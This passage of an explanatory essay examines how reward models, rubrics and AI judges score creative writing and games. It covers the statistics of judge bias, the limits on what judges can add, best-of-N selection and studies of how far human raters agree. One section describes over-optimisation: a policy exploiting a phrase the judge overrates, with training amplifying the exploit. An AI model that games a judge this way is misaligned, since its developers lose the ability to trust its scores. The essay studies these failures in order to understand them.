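# What automatically collected feedback can and cannot teach AI about artistic quality and about games people play better

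## What automatically collected feedback is, and two limits claimed for it

Automatically collected feedback is information about the quality of an AI system's output that a machine produces or gathers without asking a person to judge that output. Examples include the result of a computer game, a count of clicks and the verdict of a second AI system. Developers train models on these signals mainly because human judgement is slow and expensive. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that human annotators disagree with one another, and that these drawbacks matter most when evaluation has to run continuously during training. Automatic signals have worked well in mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether they can teach a model to write a good story or to play a game that people still play better, and the difficulty differs between the two.

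### Training by reward

A language model first learns by predicting text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model, which researchers call the policy, produces an output, and some procedure gives that output a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

Suppose someone asks a model for a 600-word story about two sisters clearing out their late father's workshop. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model writes several versions, for example eight, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. The algorithm then makes versions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Only differences within the group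 count, so a scoring procedure that gives all eight stories 0.7 teaches the model nothing.

Suppose the same model plays chess and moves a rook to an open file. (Specialised programs have long beaten the best people at chess, but I use it here because its rules are familiar.) The rules give no score for that move, only a result at the end of the game, perhaps forty moves later. The algorithm has to divide the credit or blame for that result among all the moves before it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this credit assignment problem the core bottleneck for models that act over many steps, because a single number at the end does not show which action caused the success or failure.

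### Outcome checks and behaviour logs

An outcome check is a rule or program that decides success. A person judges in advance by writing the rule, and nobody looks at the individual output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose developers rewarded correct answers, compliance with a required format, and code that ran properly. Such rules take very little compute to run and always give the same result for the same output. However, their reliability depends on how correct and complete they are, and they can check only those aspects of an output that have an unambiguous right answer. A chess program can check whether the rook move is legal and whether a position is checkmate. For the story, a program can count the words and confirm that the word "sister" appears, but a dreadful story can pass both tests.

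A behaviour log is a record of what users did: clicks, upvotes, a thumbs-up, time spent on a page. The judges are people, but they act for their own purposes, and the developer infers a verdict from what they do. Logs cost little to collect, but only developers with a popular service have them. Their main weakness is that the inference may be wrong. A reader who closes the story after two paragraphs may have disliked it, or may have stopped to answer the phone. A chess site's log would show how often players choose the rook move in that position, which is better evidence of their habits than of the move's strength.

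Some records fall between automatically collected feedback and survey answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put one question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month, on questions the visitors chose. Because it asks for a judgement, its votes are closer to survey answers than clicks are, but they accumulate as a by-product of people trying out chatbots.

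### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is a model that predicts which output people (or another AI system) would prefer. It starts from preference pairs: two outputs for the same request, with a label recording which one the judge preferred. In the usual arrangement, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes it, people supply the labels and developers fit the reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. The formula gives every output a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

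P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores one version of the sisters' story at 1.5 and another at 0.5, it predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring version with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Training widens the gap a little if the label agrees and narrows it if the label disagrees. The correction is nearly three times as large when the label disagrees, because the model had given that result a probability of only 0.27. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as the model allows.

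Because only the gap between scores enters the formula, adding ten to every score changes nothing. A reward of 1.5 therefore means only that the model predicts people will prefer the story to one that scores lower, not that the story is good. The score also doesn't distinguish a minority with a firm and different taste from general indifference, since both produce a smaller gap. If 73 readers out of 100 prefer version A, the fitted gap is about 1, and it would be the same if all 100 were wavering and each picked A 73% of the time. This may be tolerable for helpfulness in a chatbot, but a critic of art would want to know which was the case.

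Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of new stories without people, and the only further cost is computing. People gave judgements only at the start, on other stories. Collecting those judgements is the expensive part. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the conventional scalar reward model as requiring extensive human annotation.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict. Zheng and colleagues describe three formats: the model picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer with a correct solution alongside. No one needs to collect preference pairs first, although its judgments of quality still derive from human writing and, usually, from earlier training on human preferences.

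For open-ended work, developers often split the verdict into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a program adds the weights of the criteria that the output meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. A rubric for the story might give 5 points for following the request, 3 for an ending that grows out of earlier events, and minus 2 for stock phrases. A version that follows the request but has a tacked-on ending and uses stock phrases scores (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. The arithmetic is exact, but choosing the criteria and deciding whether the output meets them take judgement. Two careful readers could differ, for example, on whether an ending grows out of earlier events.

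The price of automatic grading depends heavily on which model does it. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the company Handshake AI, compared prices for grading answers to medical questions in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading commercial model, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open one. Claude graded one criterion at a time and Gemma up to three, but Gemma's lower price per word explains most of the difference. The researchers also estimated the computing needed for a run with 96,000 answers, which at these prices would cost about $12,800 to grade with Claude and $43 with Gemma.

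Researchers began replacing human labels with AI ones in 2022, when the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote principles in ordinary language and had a model use them to criticise and compare outputs. The model's comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. In 2023 researchers at Google compared the general method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), directly with training on human labels. That year Zheng and colleagues also made an influential argument for trusting AI judges. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They used general chat questions and aimed to rank chatbots rather than train them, but You and colleagues describe how developers later used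 such verdicts as training rewards.

By 2026 this was ordinary practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes reward models and AI judges as the predominant source of supervision where nobody can check quality directly. DeepSeek went further than most developers by dropping separate scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained grades outputs against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes a mixture of rules, reward models and AI judges, with answers by human experts as anchors for style. Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and note that GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and expressiveness. They caution that developers often document these practices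 only in part. The reports are good evidence that AI judges are common in training, but they don't support an estimate of the percentage.

### A missing standard and a missing skill

Sceptics make two easily confused claims about where automatic signals fail. The first is that artistic quality can't be checked against an outcome. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, says that reinforcement learning does well in mathematics and coding, where automated feedback is available, but that creative writing has no ground-truth answers, which makes rewards hard to design. A sonnet can be worthless even if a program confirms that it has fourteen lines and the right rhymes.

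The modest version of the claim is that a story's quality is a fact about the story, but nobody can write it down as a rule. The stronger version is that there is no such fact apart from how people respond, so readers' responses determine quality rather than roughly measure it. The difference matters less for training than one might expect, because under both versions the reference verdict, meaning the human judgement against which to test an automatic signal, can only come from readers, whether experts, the general public or one particular person.

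Training on stories is still possible under this claim, because a reward model will score any story and the algorithm will push the score up. But there is no independent check on the score. This is a serious problem because training can lead to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) illustrates how such a number can mislead. The study compared AI and human marks on several kinds of physics work. The models ranked answers to structured questions much as human markers did, but their ranking of short essays was indistinguishable from chance. Showing the models marked sample essays brought their average mark closer to the human one, but they still could not tell the stronger essays from the weaker. Someone who looked only at the average would have thought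 the problem was solved. The human markers were also unreliable on the essays, so the result leaves open whether the models missed real differences in quality or whether there was little agreed quality to find. Physics essays differ from short stories, but a test of AI judges on fiction has the same ambiguity.

The other claimed limit is that an AI judge may misjudge an activity it does badly. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of twenty trials. In fourteen of them it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to six, and supplying a correct solution reduced them to three. GPT-4 could solve some of the questions it misgraded when asked them separately, but the wrong answers had misled it. Weak ability is therefore one cause of bad judging, but a model that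 can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. The test was very small and current models are far stronger at mathematics than GPT-4 was, so the figures matter less than the pattern.

In a more recent case, from legal writing, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None passed the written judgment, where the best score was 37 out of 100, and when another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from those of the human assessors. This fits the claim about skill. But a written judgment also has no outcome to check it against, so we can't tell whether the marks differed because the judge lacked skill or because there is no fixed standard. You et al. describe how a judge that relies on what it already knows may penalise a valid approach simply because the approach is new to it. The same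 would apply to games, where a weak chess player may mistake a sound sacrifice for a blunder.

In chess, training can avoid this problem by using the result of a finished game instead of an AI judge's verdict. The rules determine whether the final position is checkmate, however weak the policy or the judge may be. This is also true when the policy plays against copies of itself (self-play). Giving GPT-4 the correct solution was a partial version of the same approach, because its verdict then depended partly on a fixed answer.

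Checking a game's outcome judges the result correctly, but doesn't by itself make the model play better. If the model loses all eight games in a group, the eight rewards are equal and GRPO has no differences to learn from. The check also needs rules that a program can apply. In charades, success depends on whether other people guess the word, so the check has to include those people or a stand-in for them. If it uses a stand-in, its resemblance to real guessers also has to be tested.

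A story can't be tested by playing it out, as a chess move can. Publishing it and counting the sales would just collect more human responses, in the form of a behaviour log. Waiting for a better AI judge is sensible for chess, where "better" has a definite meaning because every position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, even if nobody can compute which. Plesner and colleagues, writing about medical, legal and financial answers, posit an "oracle", an unattainable judge whose verdicts are always true and which people and models can only approximate. Such an oracle is at least well defined for the rook move, but a developer who wants a better judge of the sisters' story first has to decide which readers it should agree with.

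## Theory: how much an imperfect judge can contribute

Suppose a developer has chosen the readers, here called experts, whose verdicts on stories should count. Their time is expensive, so they grade a small sample and an AI judge grades everything else. How much the judge adds is a statistical question, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) answers it exactly for the simplest case.

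In their setting every verdict is a yes or a no. The true score, s, is 1 if the experts approve of an output and 0 if they don't. The proxy score, s̃, is the judge's verdict on the same output. Three numbers describe how the two scores relate:

- b is the share of outputs that the experts approve.
- p is the share of those approved outputs that the judge also approves.
- q is the share of the remaining outputs that the judge also rejects.

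Suppose the experts approve 70% of a model's stories (b = 0.7). The judge approves 85% of the stories the experts like (p = 0.85) and rejects 60% of the ones they don't (q = 0.6).

### Agreement and bias

Developers usually vouch for a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-4. In the example, agreement is

bp + (1 − b)q = 0.595 + 0.18 = 0.775

Judge bias is a different quantity. It measures how far the judge's average score lies above the experts' average, and it equals the share of stories that the judge wrongly approves minus the share it wrongly rejects:

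(1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p) = 0.12 − 0.105 = 0.015

The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here by luck, so the judge's approval rate is 71.5% when the true rate is 70%. Another judge with the same 77.5% agreement could make all its mistakes in one direction and give a rate of 92.5% or 47.5%. Dorner and colleagues prove that an agreement of r is compatible with a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. The bias can also change from one model to the next, so two models' true scores must differ by more than 2(1 − r) to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. That is 45 percentage points at 77.5% agreement. Even at 99% it is two points, and leading models often differ by little more than that.

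A judge can even rank models in exactly the wrong order. This can happen on a test where every question has two possible answers and the judge grades by its own. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which GPT-4 scored 84%. When they used GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of artificially improved versions of it, the ranking was badly distorted. But a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact.

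So the pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more than their number. This is worrying for art, where an AI judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the judge has learned conventional taste, it may mark writers down for departures from convention that the experts admire.

### Correcting many machine scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for removing this bias. The simplest version takes the judge's average over a large number of outputs and adds the average gap between expert and judge (expert minus judge) on the outputs both have graded. If the judge approves 71.5% of 100,000 stories, and on the 1,000 stories with expert labels it approves 1.5 percentage points more often than the experts do, the estimate is 70%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

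To see how much precision a judge can add, suppose there are so many machine verdicts that they fix the judge's average, m, almost exactly. Each story with an expert label then contributes

s − λ(s̃ − m)

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The term in brackets averages zero, so no choice of λ introduces bias. If the judge was unusually generous on the stories in the expert sample, they were probably better than usual, and the formula adjusts the estimate downwards. The variance of one contribution (its average squared distance from the mean) is

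Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, s̃) + λ² Var(s̃)

This is smallest when λ = Cov(s, s̃) / Var(s̃), and putting that value back in leaves Var(s)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the true score and the proxy. The variance of an average shrinks in proportion to the number of labels. Cutting the variance per label to 1 − ρ² of its old value is therefore worth as much as multiplying the number of expert labels by

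1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, the covariance is 0.595 − 0.7 × 0.715 = 0.0945, the variance of s is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the variance of s̃ is 0.715 × 0.285 ≈ 0.204. This gives ρ² = 0.0945² / (0.21 × 0.204), or about 0.21. Adding machine verdicts to 1,000 expert labels is therefore equivalent to having at most about 1,264 expert labels. Ten thousand verdicts are enough to reach 1,234.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this figure if it treats the two scores as black boxes, meaning that it doesn't model which stories the judge tends to misjudge. The same quantity, 1 − ρ², appears in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026), which studies how to find the best of several options from as few true observations as possible. In one simulation with eight options, the researchers made the proxy's averages rank the options in reverse order. The proxy still substantially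 reduced the number of true observations needed, once it tracked enough of the variation from one observation to the next. A judge with badly wrong averages can therefore be useful, as long as someone corrects its scores and they rise and fall with the true ones.

### The factor-of-two theorem

In their main theorem, Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, the evaluated model's own score, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at best double the effective number of expert labels.

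They interpret the condition to mean that the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Put more simply, the theorem covers any judge that agrees with the experts no more often than a judge that approves every story, which would agree with them on a share b of the stories. A judge covered by the theorem can still be useful. Suppose the experts approve 90 stories out of 100, and the judge rejects all ten bad ones plus ten good ones. Its agreement is 90%, the same as if it had approved everything. Approving everything would add no information, but this judge's ρ² is 0.44, which makes each expert label count as 1.8.

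The theorem doesn't apply to the judge in the earlier example, because 77.5% is more than 70%. A more general version does apply, and caps the saving at 2/ε when b and the agreement are both at least 0.5 and the judge's error rate is at least ε times the model's failure rate (with ε no greater than 1). Here the judge errs on 22.5% of stories and the model fails on 30%, so ε is 0.75 and the cap is about 2.67. The cap describes the best case, and an ordinary judge can do much worse, as this one does with an actual saving of 1.26.

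As stated, the condition can't hold when the experts approve fewer than half the pieces, as editors of a selective magazine normally do. But swapping the labels "approved" and "rejected" changes neither the agreement nor the correlation, so the cap of two also applies to a judge that agrees with the experts no more often than one that rejects everything. If a magazine accepts 2% of submissions, rejecting everything achieves 98% agreement. A judge with 95% agreement falls below that, so it can at most double the editors' labels.

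In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the savings were mostly below a factor of two, even where the theorem didn't apply. On MMLU, yes-or-no judges exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with expert verdicts, GPT-4 came close to two when judging some models but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the savings stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

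The limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) applies to unbiased methods, and accepting a little bias can improve the estimate somewhat. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates from the human labels and require the final estimate to be consistent with a plausible range for those rates. Their best version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% against the strongest alternative they tried, with the largest gains where human labels were scarcest. Since this kind of error normally shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, a 30% cut is equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels, which is useful but doesn't remove the need for experts.

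### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

So far the judge has only helped to measure how good a model is on average. In training, it decides which of several outputs for the same request are better. In the simplest case, called selection, the model writes 16 drafts of a story and the judge picks one.

This calculation assumes that true quality and the judge's score, each measured in standard deviations from its average, are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Each then follows a bell curve, and a draft that the judge scores at x has an expected true quality of ρx. The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the top-scored of 16 drafts gains 1.77 standard deviations of true quality with a perfect judge and 1.77ρ with an imperfect one. With ρ = 0.35 the gain is 0.62, enough to put a story ahead of about 73% of drafts. With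 ρ = 0.8 the gain is 1.41, enough to put it ahead of about 92%.

Generating more drafts does little to make up for a weak judge. The expected maximum score grows very slowly with the number of drafts, so the weaker judge would need about 20,000 drafts to match what the stronger one achieves with 16.

The correlation in this formula must be measured among drafts written for the same request. A correlation across all requests is usually higher and can be misleading. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) demonstrates this with 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each request from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Most of the overall correlation came from requests whose answers were all good or all bad, and recognizing those requests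 doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to the same one.

Landesberg also measured what share of the possible gain each judge captured, where 0% means choosing at random and 100% means always choosing the best answer. On the normal assumption this share should simply equal ρ. His results for five other judges, on a smaller set of 500 requests, come close:

| Judge | Correlation within a request | Share of possible gain |
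|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5 captured 21% with a correlation of 0.27, a little less than the formula predicts. It used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same request tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, its share on those pairs rose from 21% to 61%. However, some of the pairs were very easy, and the advantage of direct comparison disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget. Ties would also hurt training under GRPO, which learns only from score differences within a group.

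These were chat answers from several model set-ups, and the reference scores were themselves only proxies for quality. Sixteen drafts by one model probably resemble one another more closely. Landesberg tested that situation in a small trial of 24 requests, using GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, yet the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain. The sample is too small to trust the exact figure, but the result is a reason to distrust a correlation measured on texts that are easier to tell apart.

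### Why the bell curve fails for extreme outputs

The normal assumption is reasonable for 16 ordinary drafts. It becomes risky with thousands of drafts, or with a policy trained for a long time to raise the judge's score, because the result then depends on the few highest scores.

We can model the judge's score as true quality plus an error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score still indicates high quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that, as long as quality varies more than the error does, selecting for higher scores raises true quality without limit. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.) Even in this benign case, the correlation between score and quality falls to zero among the very highest scores, so the scores can be used to identify good outputs but not to find the best of them.

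Real errors may have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve implies. *Whether or Where?* (2026) works out the consequences for a quality score that has a maximum. With normal errors, more drafts keep helping, but the number needed for each further improvement grows rapidly. With exponential tails, the gain levels off. With even heavier tails, quality rises at first and then falls back to that of a randomly picked draft.

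For example, suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that the judge wildly overrates, and that such drafts are no better than average. Among 16 drafts, there is a 1.6% chance of finding one, so the judge's choice is nearly always sound. Among 5,000 drafts, the chance is over 99%, and the winner is almost certainly an average story that contains the phrase. Reinforcement learning can be worse, because it makes whatever wins more common in the next round. A correlation measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the outputs that training will eventually produce.

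False approvals cause a related problem for a judge that only passes or fails each draft. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a random draft from those the judge has passed. If false approvals are rare and there are only a few drafts, the system does nearly as well as it would with a judge that never approves a bad draft. With many drafts, false approvals limit the share of submitted drafts that are good. In the earlier example, experts will like at most 83% (0.595 / 0.715) of the stories the judge passes, compared with 70% of unfiltered stories.

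The same judge is much less useful when good stories are rare. Suppose only one story in 100 meets the experts' standard, and the judge still approves 85% of the good stories and 40% of the others. About 2.1% of the stories it approves will be good. For half of them to be good, it would have to approve fewer than 1% of the weak stories.

### Is judging easier than making?

Dorner and colleagues note one important exception to their pessimistic conclusion. When judging an output is much easier than producing it, the judge may be accurate enough that the cap of two doesn't apply, even if it couldn't produce the output itself. Many people think art is like this. A listener who can't write a tune can tell a good one from a bad one, so perhaps a model that writes dull stories can still recognise a good story.

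Computer science has a precise version of this idea. P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. A large sudoku, for example, is hard to fill in but easy to check. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most experts believe they are not. In *Reasons to believe*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues for that view from everyday experience. He writes that if P equalled NP, "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", because there would be no basic gap between recognising a solution and finding it.

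*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the independent writer Gwern, quotes a more careful remark that Aaronson made in a 2017 survey. Aaronson notes that the P versus NP question concerns only creative work that a program can quickly verify. If P equalled NP in a practical way, writing Mozart-quality symphonies would reduce to the "seemingly easier" problem of writing a program to recognise great art. Someone might train such a program on the preferences of hundreds of experts, but he says we can't determine mathematically how well it would work.

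The remark therefore supports AI judges less than it first appears to. The rules of sudoku supply a checker, but developers lack one for art, and P and NP give no reason to think that they can build one. Even a perfect checker would not be enough. If one draft in a million is a masterpiece, the model has to write roughly a million drafts before the checker can find a masterpiece, unless training on lesser successes makes them more common.

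Gwern tried the approach in 2019 and 2020, training reward models on about 7,400 ratings of short computer-generated pieces of music and poetry. The resulting music won only 93 of his 210 blind comparisons. He suspected that he had too few ratings, and the models were tiny by present standards, so the result illustrates the difficulty but isn't evidence that the method can't work.

Everyday experience supports the claim that judging is easier, but mostly for large differences in quality. Landesberg's data include deliberately bad answers, and when the judge compared one of these with a normal answer, it chose correctly 98% of the time. Between answers of similar quality, it was right in 68% of the cases where it picked one. A listener who can tell Mozart from a beginner has shown that they can judge large differences, but improving a competent writer requires judging small ones, because all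 the drafts are competent.

Games show that the argument depends on what someone is judging. Recognising checkmate is far easier than reaching it, but judging a rook move in the middle of the game requires working out how the opponent could reply, which is a large part of playing well.

Even if judging stories is easier than writing them, it has to be much easier for the judge to contribute a lot. ρ would have to be about 0.95 for the judge to make each expert label as useful as ten. That may be impossible because experts disagree with each other, so no judge can agree with all of them.

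### What "less accurate than the model" means for taste

When a test has right answers, b and the judge's agreement are comparable. On yes-or-no questions, b is the share the model answers correctly, and agreement is the share the judge answers correctly. Dorner and colleagues limit their comparison to tasks like this, where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

For stories, b is the experts' approval rate, which depends on how strict they are. If the question changes from "Is this publishable?" to "Should this win a prize?", b might fall from 70% to 2%. Almost any judge would then count as "more accurate" than the model, even though the model's writing would be no worse. The comparison with a rubber stamp still makes sense, but it doesn't show whether the judge or the model has better taste.

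Direct comparisons avoid the problem of strictness, but they show the same thing. Suppose the experts compare stories by two equally good models. Each model wins half the time, so b is 0.5, and the theorem's condition covers only a judge that is no better than a coin toss. The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies. If the judge agrees with the experts equally often whichever model wins, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. At 80% agreement, ρ is 0.6 and each expert label is worth about 1.56 labels without the judge. To double the value of each label, the judge must agree with the experts just over 85% of the time.

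For artistic quality, ρ is the more useful number, and using it doesn't require deciding whether the judge could have written the story. It does require choosing which experts to compare the judge with. A judge may agree closely with prize juries and hardly at all with the general public, and it would then have a different ρ and need a different correction for each group. Dorner and colleagues point out that the formula applies equally when the cheap verdicts come from paid online raters standing in for experts, so a poll of ordinary readers is only as useful a guide to what critics think as its correlation with the critics allows.

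## Studies of human raters: how far people agree about artistic quality

An AI judge can match its chosen readers more closely when those readers agree more with one another. Long before psychologists began measuring such agreement, philosophers argued over whose judgment should count.

David Hume argued in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that the joint verdict of good critics is "the true standard of taste and beauty". He held that beauty is a feeling in the person who perceives a work, but that some people are better placed to have the feeling than others. A good critic has good sense, practice, wide experience of other works, freedom from prejudice and delicacy of perception. Hume illustrates this delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the bystanders laugh at both until someone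 empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume allowed for two kinds of difference that no training removes, which come from temperament and from the customs of a time and place. For example, a man of twenty may prefer Ovid and a man of fifty Tacitus without either being mistaken.

Immanuel Kant agreed that beauty involves a feeling, but in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) he denied that a panel could settle whether something is beautiful. Someone who calls Canary wine pleasant will accept the correction "pleasant to me", but someone who calls a poem beautiful is claiming that everyone ought to agree. No rule can prove that claim, because no set of features guarantees that a poem is beautiful. Other people's praise can't prove it either. Kant describes a young poet who keeps believing his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends dislike it. He changes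 his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his judgement.

Hume and Kant disagree about how much a high rate of agreement would establish, even if a developer looks at the same data on both accounts. On Hume's account, the developer could in principle measure artistic quality by finding the right critics and polling them. On Kant's account, the poll records how people responded, so even a signal that predicted the results perfectly would be evidence about readers rather than proof of a poem's quality.

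### Consensual assessment

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned something close to Hume's panel into a laboratory method, the consensual assessment technique. It treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. The researcher recruits people with experience of the field and gives them no training and no definition of creativity. The judges work alone, see the products in different random orders, and rate them relative to one another rather than against an absolute standard. The researcher then checks how well the ratings agree, and uses their average as the score only if agreement is high.

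It often is high. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, cite Amabile's work as evidence that expert judgements of prose and poetry contain a signal that a model could learn. But the agreement that researchers report for this method usually describes the average of the whole panel, and an average can be stable even when its members differ a good deal. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k judges is

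kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between two judges is r = 0.4, a panel of ten has a reliability of about 0.87. A second panel of ten would therefore rank the works in nearly the same order, though two individual judges would still often disagree. Even an AI judge that perfectly predicted the average of a very large panel would correlate at only √0.4, or 0.63, with one of its members. The method therefore supports the claim that panels of experts share a standard more strongly than the claim that any particular expert's verdict is predictable.

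### Experts, lay readers and AI judges on the same stories

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared three kinds of judge. They asked 60 ordinary people and 60 language models to write stories of about five sentences, each including three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Removing unusable entries left 431 stories. Two experts and three AI judges (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated every story for creativity on a five-point scale. Ninety-six lay readers rated 273 of the stories, with five readers for each. All the judges also guessed whether a person or a model had written each story.

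| | Experts | Lay readers | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average creativity, human stories | 3.58 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Average creativity, AI stories | 2.33 | 3.65 | 4.26 |
| Agreement within the group | 0.62–0.90 | 0.43–0.71 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Correct guesses about the author | 94% | 81% | 71% |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the stories rather than between the judges. Each range covers several questions, and the range for the AI judges excludes their guesses about authorship, on which they agreed much less. On creativity, the three AI judges agreed very closely, but they differed from the experts even more than the lay readers did. If the experts' verdict is the standard, a developer would have been wrong to take the AI judges' consistency as a sign of accuracy.

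The researchers then looked for features of the stories that predicted the ratings. The experts gave higher marks to stories whose content differed from that of other stories on the same three words. The lay readers and the AI judges gave lower marks to such stories, and higher marks to those that used many different words. Yet when the lay readers explained how they had recognised AI stories, they complained of wordiness and pointless adjectives. They seem to have disliked some of the elaborate language but still counted it as creative.

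Part of the gap may come from exposure rather than expertise. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. The experts read all 431 stories and could easily have tired of it. The lay readers read about 14 each on average, and may have found a story inventive that would seem stale after 400. An AI judge that scores each story in a separate prompt has the same disadvantage, since it never sees the others. Hume required critics to have compared many works, and a developer could partly meet that requirement by showing the judge many stories at once.

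The experts were also two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience, not professional writers or editors. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite earlier research that found such "quasi-experts" about as reliable as full experts, but reliability doesn't show that professional critics would have reached the same verdict. The experts may have marked down stories they recognised as machine-made, but recognition alone can't explain the result, because the lay readers usually recognised the AI stories and still preferred them.

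### Learning a style from an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes an experiment with more accomplished writers, which found a similar difference between experts and lay readers, a difference that later largely disappeared. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage's content. Three AI models received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

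In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. They cut each author's books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to write the original excerpt from its description. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers judged the AI passage better written.

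| AI system | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author | 57.8% | 69.9% |

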